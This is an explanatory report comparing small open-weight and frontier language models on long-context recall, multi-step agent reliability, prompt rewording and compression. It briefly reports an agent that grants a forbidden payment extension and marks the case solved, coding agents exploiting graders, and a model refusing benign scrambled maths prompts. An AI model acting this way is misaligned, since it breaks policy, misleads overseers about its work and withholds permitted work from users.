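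E4B also beats Gemma 3 27B by about 12 to 21 points on three of the four measures, with less than a third of the parameters. Better training and design can improve the use of long contexts more than the recall of rare facts, because text in the prompt doesn't have to be stored in the model's parameters.

A longer input can make a smaller model's answers worse even when the extra text is useful. Google DeepMind also tested translation between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a grammar book as the only guide. When the models were given the whole book instead of half, Gemma 4 12B's score for translating into Kalamang fell from 45.1 to 41.9, while Gemma 4 31B's rose from 52.9 to 54.3. For translating into English, both scores fell, by 4.4 points for the 12B and 2.4 for the 31B.

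Larger models don't always rank higher, however. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models of many sizes at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median loss was 10.4 points, and most models made up answers more often when asked about things the documents never mention. A model with 405 billion parameters fell from 12th place to 17th, behind several much smaller models.

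Direct comparisons with current closed models are rarer. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world graphs amid distracting text. Across different kinds of distracting text, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small model, scored 38 to 46 per cent. Two of the cheaper closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 41 to 50 and 72 to 88. The small model was nearly level with Luna and more than 30 points behind Gemini. In a separate run at greater lengths, Gemini went from 71 per cent at 200,000 tokens to 60 at 922,000, and Luna stayed between 38 and 44, but neither change was statistically significant.

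#### Following changes and learning patterns

In some tasks, the answer depends on the whole input rather than on a single sentence. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two skills such tasks require, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out the current state after many changes. In one task, balls sit under cups on 100 tables, and the model reads a long list of swaps and then has to locate three of the balls. Pattern learning means using many past cases to predict something new, such as a chess player's next move.

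The open-weight models in the main comparison, several of them small, scored above 90 per cent on finding facts in contexts of 128,000 tokens. But they did about as well as simple guessing strategies, or worse, on state tracking and pattern learning. Some models' scores fell by up to 80 per cent as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Frontier models also struggled with some of the state-tracking tasks. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other closed models had nearly perfect scores for finding facts, but they often failed to beat the guessing strategies on three of the six state-tracking tasks. Nobody can calculate how far small models lag at a level that frontier models haven't reached.

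Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. The reasoning versions of two small models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B, did worse than their base models. Some reasoning models wrote out every swap until they ran out of tokens, and raising the limit beyond 16,000 tokens brought little further gain. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code. Code could track the cups easily, so a small model with a code tool might do much better. The results matter most for long agent sessions, where a model has to keep track of files it has changed.

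### Memory for stored keys and values

The cache that grows with the length of a text holds keys and values. In ordinary attention, each layer computes one of each for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to decide which values to read. Keeping them saves the model from recomputing them at each step. The size of the cache is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

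The 2 is for keys and values. In Qwen3.5-9B, according to Qwen, only 8 of the 32 layers use this kind of attention, each with 4 key-value heads of size 256. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, 8,000 tokens take up

2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 8,000 = 0.26 gigabytes

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 layers with full attention | 0.26 GB | 8.4 GB |
| The same model with all 32 layers | 1.05 GB | 33.6 GB |

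A 4-bit file of this model takes up about 6 GB, so at 256,000 tokens the stored keys and values need more memory than the model itself. Together they would nearly fill the memory of a 16 GB laptop, not counting the operating system. Many machines that can run the model therefore can't use Qwen's full advertised window of 262,144 tokens unless the user compresses the cache. Qwen says the window can be extended to about a million tokens, but by the same formula the cache would then take 33 GB, more than a 32 GB graphics card holds.

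### Cheaper attention and what it can lose

Qwen's other 24 layers use linear attention, which compresses everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. The summary needs no more memory for a book than for a page, but it can't keep every detail. The 8 full-attention layers are there to look up exact words.

Gemma 4 uses a sliding window instead. In most of its models, five out of six layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole context. For the 31-billion-parameter model, Google DeepMind gives a cache size of 1.10 GB at 32,000 tokens, with 8 bits per number. Eight times as much text would need at most 8.8 GB. Together with the 4-bit model's 19.2 GB, that just fits on a 32 GB card. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for gaming cards set aside 6.6 GiB for only 8,000 tokens, so newer designs have considerably relaxed the memory limit on context length.

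The drawback is that only the global layers can connect distant passages directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* claims that the mix saves memory without hurting performance on complex long-context tasks. The scores above can't confirm this, because every Gemma 4 model uses the mix. Testing the claim would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one with the mix and one with full attention in every layer.

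Extending a model's context window can also make the model worse at short tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares short-window and long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Ai2's OLMo 3. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. Someone who mostly asks short questions may be better off with the shorter window, if the developer offers a choice. For long documents, retrieval sometimes works better even when the full text fits. *UNREAL* (2026) reports higher scores from selected chunks than from the whole input on one set of tests.

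### Learning long contexts from short texts

Models get little training on long texts because most training documents are short. In one of Meta's pre-training datasets, the median document has 466 words and 99 per cent have fewer than about 5,000. By comparison, a 128,000-token window holds close to 100,000 words.

One remedy, described in *ACC* (2026), is to turn agents' long records of their searches and programming into training examples. This raised one model's MRCR score from 50.2 to 68.3, about level with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has nearly eight times as many active parameters. That ratio counts only active parameters, so the improved model may still be too large for a laptop.

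Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, tried to do without any long texts. Their student model had 1.1 billion parameters, and its teacher, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had 109 billion. The student first trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens, then on another 10 billion in sequences of 128,000, each made up of many unrelated short documents. The researchers blocked attention between documents, so the student was never trained to connect distant passages.

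One version of the student learned to predict the actual next token, and the other learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Before the second stage, the student scored zero on the long-context tests. Afterwards, the version that learned from the teacher's probabilities did better than the other on both the needle test and RULER, under all three position settings tested.

The explanation they propose depends on how these models encode position. A method called RoPE splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates pair i by an angle of

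position × b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the number of dimensions and b is a base that the developer chooses. Low-numbered pairs turn quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while high-numbered pairs turn slowly and distinguish distant tokens. With a base of 10,000, even the slowest pair completes a turn within about 63,000 tokens (2π × 10,000), so positions in a 128,000-token input become harder to tell apart. The student did best with a base of 10,000 for the short sequences and 500,000 for the long ones.

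To test whether position affects the teacher's output, the researchers gave it the same 2,048-token passage 64 times in a row, again with no attention between copies. Its ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same from copy to copy, but their probabilities and order shifted. A student trained to match those probabilities may therefore learn something about position that the text alone doesn't contain.

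Huber and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Both versions of the student also trained with the 128,000-token window, so the teacher may have strengthened the ability without being its only source. They tested only one teacher and one student, and only on finding information.

If the result holds for other models, a developer with a capable teacher model won't need a collection of long documents to teach small models to find facts in long inputs. The lag on that skill should be short, much as it is for contest mathematics, and Gemma 4's RULER scores are consistent with this. The experiment gives no reason to expect a short lag on MRCR, GraphWalks or state tracking, where the gaps are larger.

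### Has a 9-billion-parameter model caught up?

The best-known evidence that small models have caught up on long documents is that Qwen3.5-9B beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model 13 times its size. Qwen's model card lists scores of 55.2 against 48.2 on LongBench v2, and 63.0 against 50.7 on AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis' test of reasoning over long documents. Qwen also published scores for larger models.

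| Model | LongBench v2 | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 44.8 | 49.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.6 | 30.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.6 | 66.1 |

The comparison with gpt-oss-120B is weak, since even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 beats it, as does Qwen3-235B-A22B from the previous generation. Software faults may also have lowered gpt-oss-120B's scores on long inputs. *ACC* attributes the model's low MRCR scores largely to errors in handling its special chat format, though these may not have affected LongBench v2.

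The table still shows progress. Qwen3.5-9B beat Qwen's own 30-billion-parameter model of July 2025 by 10 points on LongBench v2 and 14 on AA-LCR. But the size of that gain depends on Qwen's own testing. Design for Online's *Qwen* cites an Artificial Analysis score of 38 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B on AA-LCR, compared with Qwen's 63.0. Different settings could explain part of the difference, although the two sources nearly agree on GPQA Diamond, with 78.6 and 81.7. A score of 38 would put Qwen3.5-9B behind gpt-oss-120B on AA-LCR.

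GPT-5 mini is a better comparator and allows a rough estimate of the lag. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Qwen began releasing the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026. Qwen3.5-27B passed GPT-5 mini's 56.8 on LongBench v2, so small models reached that level about six months later. The lag behind the frontier is probably longer, because GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5 and a stronger model may have reached 56.8 earlier. On AA-LCR, none of the small models in the table had reached GPT-5 mini's 68.0, so that lag is more than six months.

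## Reliability over many steps in agent tasks

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or changing a record, reads the result and chooses the next action. A long job can take hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil it, so a small model can nearly match frontier models on single steps and still finish far fewer jobs. The best evidence on small models comes from business tasks with about a dozen actions each. Most published measurements on jobs that take hours are of large models.

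### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs an error, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The longest task that succeeds with probability s is then

n = ln s ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
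| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

A test of single steps would barely distinguish a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right from one that gets 99.9 per cent right, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

The formula underestimates success when an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. If an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.5 per cent, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 per cent. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. One mistake can lead to others, and a model may always fail at one kind of task and never at another.

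### Carrying out a known plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and a run counted as failed from the model's first mistake onward.

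The main experiment used seven small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but this predicted performance over longer runs poorly. Larger models lasted longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50 per cent completion rate within 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. The formula gives the same result for a model with about 95.5 per cent accuracy per turn. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly over many turns. Most of their difficulty came from updating the total while doing both.

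Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers in the conversation. When all of those answers were correct, larger models lost less accuracy by turn 100, and some with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell even in the largest models. A model becomes more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contains its earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

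Turning on reasoning mode stopped earlier mistakes from making Qwen3 models less accurate. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped, but it is safe only when the model no longer needs them. Telling the models to check their earlier work gave mixed results and used up the context window sooner. Even with reasoning on, larger models lasted longer than smaller ones when each turn required ten additions.

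A separate test measured how many numbers a frontier model could add in a single turn while getting at least 80 per cent of the totals right. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those results correspond to 99.99 and 99.95 per cent accuracy per step, a difference too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

Adding numbers is much simpler than real agent work, which offers many possible actions and chances to undo mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and estimated that 20 to 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, though they judged the cases by hand.

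Lasn's laptop tests show a similar contrast on a very small scale. Gemma 4 E4B handled all 14 questions about when and how to call a tool. Of the six tasks that required a loop of actions, it passed three without reasoning and five with it.

### Repeating the same task

An average success rate can't show whether a model will do the same job correctly tomorrow. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle airline and shop customers' requests, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If a model succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

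pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Three successes in four trials give a pass^2 of 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls.

GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of attempts at the shop tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25 per cent, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2 per cent. The model must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others, and the simple formula doesn't account for this clustering.

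*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful repeated-trial results for small models. It tests models of many sizes on Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark, whose 507 tasks include refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT requests. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows company policy and changes records, and a program then checks the final database. Each model attempted every task 20 times. In the table, the two Qwen models are small, Kimi K3 is a very large open-weight model, and the rest are closed.

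| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0 | 148 | 359 |

The small model Qwen3.8-27B could do most of the tasks, but few of them reliably. Its average is more than three-quarters of Claude Opus 5's, but it solved only 7.5 per cent of tasks on every attempt, less than a sixth of Opus's share. The paper's pass^20 figure for Qwen is higher, at 10.9 per cent, because it uses an estimate that gives some credit for near misses.

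The lag looks longer for reliability than for average success. GPT-5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. By August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.2 on average success but was still no better at solving tasks on every attempt.

Size doesn't explain all of this. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average score, yet Astra solved over three times as many tasks on every attempt. Training or settings may account for the difference. A model that gives nearly the same response on each attempt will have more tasks that it always solves and more that it always fails. In a related coding test, the researchers could not verify the settings of the Claude models.

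The ranking reverses if the user can recognise a correct result and try again. Qwen3.8-27B solved 453 tasks at least once, compared with 401 for Claude Opus 5. That is an advantage for a programmer with good tests, but much less useful when an action is hard to undo. The benchmark resets its database after each attempt, which a shop can't do after issuing a refund.

#### How the attempts failed

ThinkingBox also shows how often agents recover from errors. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 12.1 tool calls per attempt, of which 2.5 returned errors. If errors had been independent and any error had made the attempt fail, the model would have succeeded about 6 per cent of the time, rather than 52 per cent. Some errors were only failed searches, but the model must have recovered from many of the others.

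Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by type. Multiplying each type's share of a model's failures by that model's failure rate gives the share of all attempts that failed that way, which can be compared between the two models.

| Failure, as a share of all attempts | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recover from a tool error | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| Left the user's request unresolved | 7.8% | 0.3% |
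| Never made the required change | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Made the wrong change | 1.0% | 0.7% |

About half of the 15-point gap comes from conversations that Qwen ended with the request unresolved. These failures may be easier to fix than weak reasoning, since a program can keep a job open until certain conditions are met. However, each failure gets only one label, and the rules check for tool errors first, so a failure labeled as a tool error may also have had other problems.

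An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it succeeded. Across 12 models, 81 per cent of failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had changed something. In one of these attempts, a customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill. The agent looked up her record, which showed that she had already had the maximum of two extensions. It then granted a third and marked the case as solved, and no tool reported an error.

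### Time horizons

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter.

METR estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 58 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. That put it level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the lag was eight to nine months. These figures come from an older version of METR's method and aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

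Under the compounding formula, the 80 per cent horizon is always about a third of the 50 per cent one, so Kimi's would be 19 minutes. Its measured horizon of 15 minutes is fairly close, but the ratio can't show how errors are spread across repeated attempts. Someone delegating work needs to know this because, as *Beyond pass@1* points out, a model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks may have a consistent approach, or it may do well on some runs and fail completely on others.

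METR doesn't appear to have published a time horizon for any current small model. Thinking Machines gives a figure of 37 seconds for a research version of Inkling 2 Mini, but it can't be used instead because the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Estimating a horizon from a composite index would assume that a small model's agent skills keep pace with its other skills, which is the question at issue.

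### Small models as coding agents

Small models are close to the frontier on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test in which coding agents fix reported faults in existing software. In results that Raschka discusses, Cohere listed a score of 73.4 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model released in April 2026. In CAISI's tests the following month, GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 per cent, although the two sets of results come from different software.

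Cohere's table also shows how quickly the small model's score falls on other tests.

| Test | Type of work | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 80.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 73.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 51.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software work | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Harder command-line tasks | 35.0 |

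Harder tests lower every model's score, so this decline alone doesn't show that the lag is longer.

Scores also depend on the agent software. Cohere reports a Terminal-Bench 2 score of 51.5 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B, but the model scored 24.6 per cent on the public leaderboard, according to AI Productivity's *Qwen3.6-35B Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0*. With another agent program, Uni-Agent, it scored 42.5 per cent, according to the program's *Inference and Verification* documentation. On the public leaderboard, the small model still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.6 per cent) and Alibaba's far larger Qwen3-Coder-480B (23.9 per cent).

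Small models that run on a gaming card can complete some of the long coding tasks in newer tests. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a benchmark that sets 113 long engineering tasks and grades each agent's finished code in a clean environment. Inkling 2 Mini scored 48.2 per cent on it, ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and well ahead of Gemma 4 26B A4B, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*. Calculating how far the model lags the frontier would require the date when a frontier model first passed 48 per cent with the same software.

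Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives less direct evidence for the opposite conclusion. Its new tasks are hard even for a much larger model, Inkling Small, which scored 0.5 per cent. Small models could still score higher, since Qwen3.8-27B beats Inkling Small on the composite index that includes this test.

The longest coding tasks were still difficult for frontier models in mid-2026. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that took an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. The leading coding agents solved fewer than 30 per cent of them. In 13.8 per cent of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grading program instead of doing the work, so even a passing score needs to be checked. How far small models lag on projects of this length is unknown.

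### Are small models good enough for most steps?

Much of an agent's work is routine, such as filling in a form or choosing which program to call. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at Nvidia argue that small models, by which they mostly mean those under 10 billion parameters, can do most of this routine work. They propose using small models by default and calling a large one only for general reasoning or open conversation. Developers could log the agent's calls, group similar ones, and train a small specialized model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, keeping large models for hard reasoning, safety-critical decisions and very long inputs.

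The compounding formula shows why combining small and large models could work. Suppose a job has 90 routine steps, each of which a small model gets right 99.9 per cent of the time, and 10 hard ones, each of which it gets right 95 per cent of the time. The small model completes the whole job 55 per cent of the time. If a large model takes over the hard steps and gets each right 99.5 per cent of the time, the success rate rises to 87 per cent, and the small model still does 90 of the 100 steps.

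The main difficulty, as the same example shows, is that the system has to identify which steps are hard. An agent that grants a forbidden payment extension and closes the case gives no sign that it needed help. The Nvidia researchers' evidence also comes mostly from short tests of tool calling, instruction following and code, which provide little evidence of how well a model completes whole jobs.

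One of the three objections they answer is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that a developer can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break complex problems into parts simple enough for it. The ThinkingBox results partly support the fine-tuning argument. After reinforcement learning on 187 separate tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's average rose from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's. But the paper's table of repeated trials leaves out the tuned models, so it doesn't show whether they became more reliable. Training also took 24 data-centre graphics cards, and a similar but lighter method raised Qwen3.5-9B only from 5.7 to 13.3 per cent.

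Another objection is that large providers can keep their servers busy and spread their costs, which may cancel out the savings from a smaller model. The Nvidia researchers estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, but they accept that it is an open question whether large providers' advantages cancel out those savings. Li and colleagues priced every attempt at the cheapest suitable online rates in September 2026 and found that the small model had no cost advantage.

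| Model | Cost per successful attempt | Total cost per task solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.18 | $24.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

Qwen's tokens are cheap, but it used more than twice as many per attempt as GPT-5.4 on the shop tasks. Someone who already owns a graphics card pays for electricity instead of tokens and has to wait while the model runs, so these prices matter most to people renting a server.

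The remaining objection is that the industry has already built its tools and data centres around large models. The Nvidia researchers concede that this could keep large models dominant even if small ones would be good enough.

The case for training small models to produce one strict output format is weaker now that ordinary software can enforce the format. In Lasn's tests, all 60 replies followed the format because the program blocked any token that would have broken it. In four of the six runs, the package-name field still contained a version number, an error that a format check can't catch.

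### Testing an agent on real work

A useful test starts with about 20 jobs from the user's own work and a program that checks the final files or records. Each job should start from the same state every time, and the agent should use the compressed model file that the user plans to run. Slightly rewording the request between attempts helps, because a model may repeat one answer when random sampling is turned off.

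*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) groups jobs into those the agent always, sometimes and never completes. Ten attempts per job are enough to sort jobs this way, but not to prove that the agent is reliable. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. Twenty out of twenty raise that lower limit only to 86 per cent.

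A comparison of two models' reliability should give both the same jobs and focus on those that only one model completes on every attempt. If one model has 12 such jobs and the other has 3, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time.

Task length is easiest to vary when the work is repetitive. If an agent updates all 5 records correctly in 90 per cent of attempts, the compounding formula predicts a success rate of 66 per cent for 20 records and 19 per cent for 80. A lower measured rate suggests earlier mistakes or the growing context are causing new errors, and shorter sessions may help. A higher rate suggests the agent is repairing some of its mistakes.

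The tester can use the log of each failed attempt to find where it went wrong. For every tool error, the tester should note whether the agent fixed it, worked around it or carried on as if the action had succeeded. Wrong changes that produced no error should be counted separately, because only the check of the final state will reveal them.

The cost should include the failures:

cost per finished job = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successful attempts

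If an attempt costs 5 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, each finished job costs 20 cents on average, and someone also has to find and undo the three failed attempts. For an agent running on a home computer, time is often a more useful measure than money. If each attempt takes 15 minutes and half of them succeed, each finished job takes 30 minutes on average.

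## Robustness to rewording, unfamiliar problems and compression

Benchmarks usually put each question to a model in one wording, and developers usually report scores for the uncompressed model. Someone using a small model at home words requests in many ways, brings problems that no benchmark contains and often runs a compressed file. A tester can measure the effect of each difference separately:

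- The spread over wordings is a model's best accuracy minus its worst when the same questions appear in several wordings or formats.
- The drop on altered problems is its accuracy on familiar problems minus its accuracy on changed versions of them.
- The loss from compression is the uncompressed model's accuracy minus the compressed file's accuracy on identical questions.

Small models do much worse than the best closed models when a problem's text is heavily scrambled. The evidence on rewording is mixed, and some large models are as sensitive to it as small ones.

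### Rewording the question

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured how much the scores of ten small models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, varied with the prompt on 500 questions from each of five tests. They used four versions of each prompt, which either paraphrased the instructions, reordered them, added three worked examples or framed the task less directly. The table gives the gap between the best and worst version, in percentage points, for seven of the models.

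| Model | Parameters | SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 billion | 20.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 billion | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 billion | 45.6 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (distilled) | 7.0 billion | 91.6 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
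| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 50.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 9.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Model size predicted robustness poorly. The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five tests, and with only ten models, none of these values differs clearly from zero. A model can also have a small spread and still perform badly. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely varied but was only about 28 per cent.

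The distilled DeepSeek model's 92-point spread may reflect the marking more than the model, because the marking program read only the first character of each reply. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five of the other models to reason before answering, average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 80 to 14 per cent, because replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same replies for the final answer brought the average back to 76 per cent. They left the prompt that asked for reasoning out of the spreads, but the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model and may start by reasoning whatever the wording.

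Rewording can also break software that reads a model's output. On the film reviews, after one paraphrase, a program could extract a confidence figure from only 0.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's replies.

Studies that include larger models disagree about whether size reduces sensitivity to prompt wording and format. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models in the same series get larger, and that mixture-of-experts models tend to be more sensitive than dense ones. On questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports a deviation across formats of 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.6 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3 showed the opposite pattern, with 5.9 points for the 27-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for a smaller one. Versions of GPT-5.2, a closed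 model, also varied substantially.

Large models have long been sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, which was slightly more sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter version. Because results conflict on whether larger models are more robust to wording, nobody can estimate in months how far small models lag.

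### Altering a familiar problem

A model trained on thousands of similar problems, or on the test itself, may fail when the details change. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known early test of this, turned the school maths problems in GSM8K into templates, filled them with new names and numbers, and in one version added an irrelevant fact.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a gentler test, which swaps the names in a GSM8K problem or rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars". It counts a flip when a model solves the original but not the altered version. Testers should also count changes in the other direction. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points even though 18 answers have changed.

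New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score may not mean that the model relied on familiar text. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided this by leaving the mathematics alone and disguising only the text. They applied 13 reversible changes to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Five of them look like this:

| Change | Start of the problem |
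|---|---|
| None | Let p be the least prime number for which … |
| Double negatives | Let p be the not not least not not prime … |
| Opposites | Forbid p be the most antiprime … (with a list defining "most" as "least", and so on) |
| Wrappers | Let 3(p) be the least prime 2(number) … (with a list defining each wrapper) |
| Two problems, word by word | Let Let p ABCD be be the a least tetrahedron … |
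| Alternate lines backwards | Let p be the least prime number / vitisop a stsixe ereht hcihw rof |

The prompt included the rule and an instruction to recover the problem before solving it, except with the double negatives. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent over the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a small distilled model, and by 47 per cent for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 per cent, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the prompts as attacks.

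These losses exaggerate what most users would see. All the models performed fairly well when words were changed, as with opposites and wrappers. The small models failed mainly when the letters were out of order, which is hard for a system that processes text as tokens. On the 2024 problems with every other line written backwards, Gemini scored 99 per cent and the Qwen model scored 16 per cent. A short program could unscramble such text before it reaches the model. Answers that ran past 32,000 tokens also counted as failures, which penalises a model that needs a long time to decode the problem.

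In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, unaltered problems into a single prompt and marked only the last. Accuracy fell for every open-weight model tested, at sizes from 7 to 120 billion parameters, with no sign that size helped. The closed models held up better. While working on the last problem, three of the small models still directed 10 to 16.5 per cent of the attention in their middle and late layers to the earlier problems. Starting a new conversation for each problem is an easy precaution.

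Irrelevant material in a problem also lowers accuracy. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), which tests small reasoning models, adding distractions lowered accuracy more than shuffling words did. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that for most models, including commercial ones, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the amount of added material, and that material containing numbers lowered it more.

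### What compression costs at 8, 4 and 1 bit

Compressing a model to 8 bits per parameter usually causes little loss in performance, although most tests cover only a few skills. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Llama model and a Qwen model, and finds that neither precision is consistently better for recovering from failed tool calls. The result depended on the prompt and on whether the software repaired badly formatted replies.

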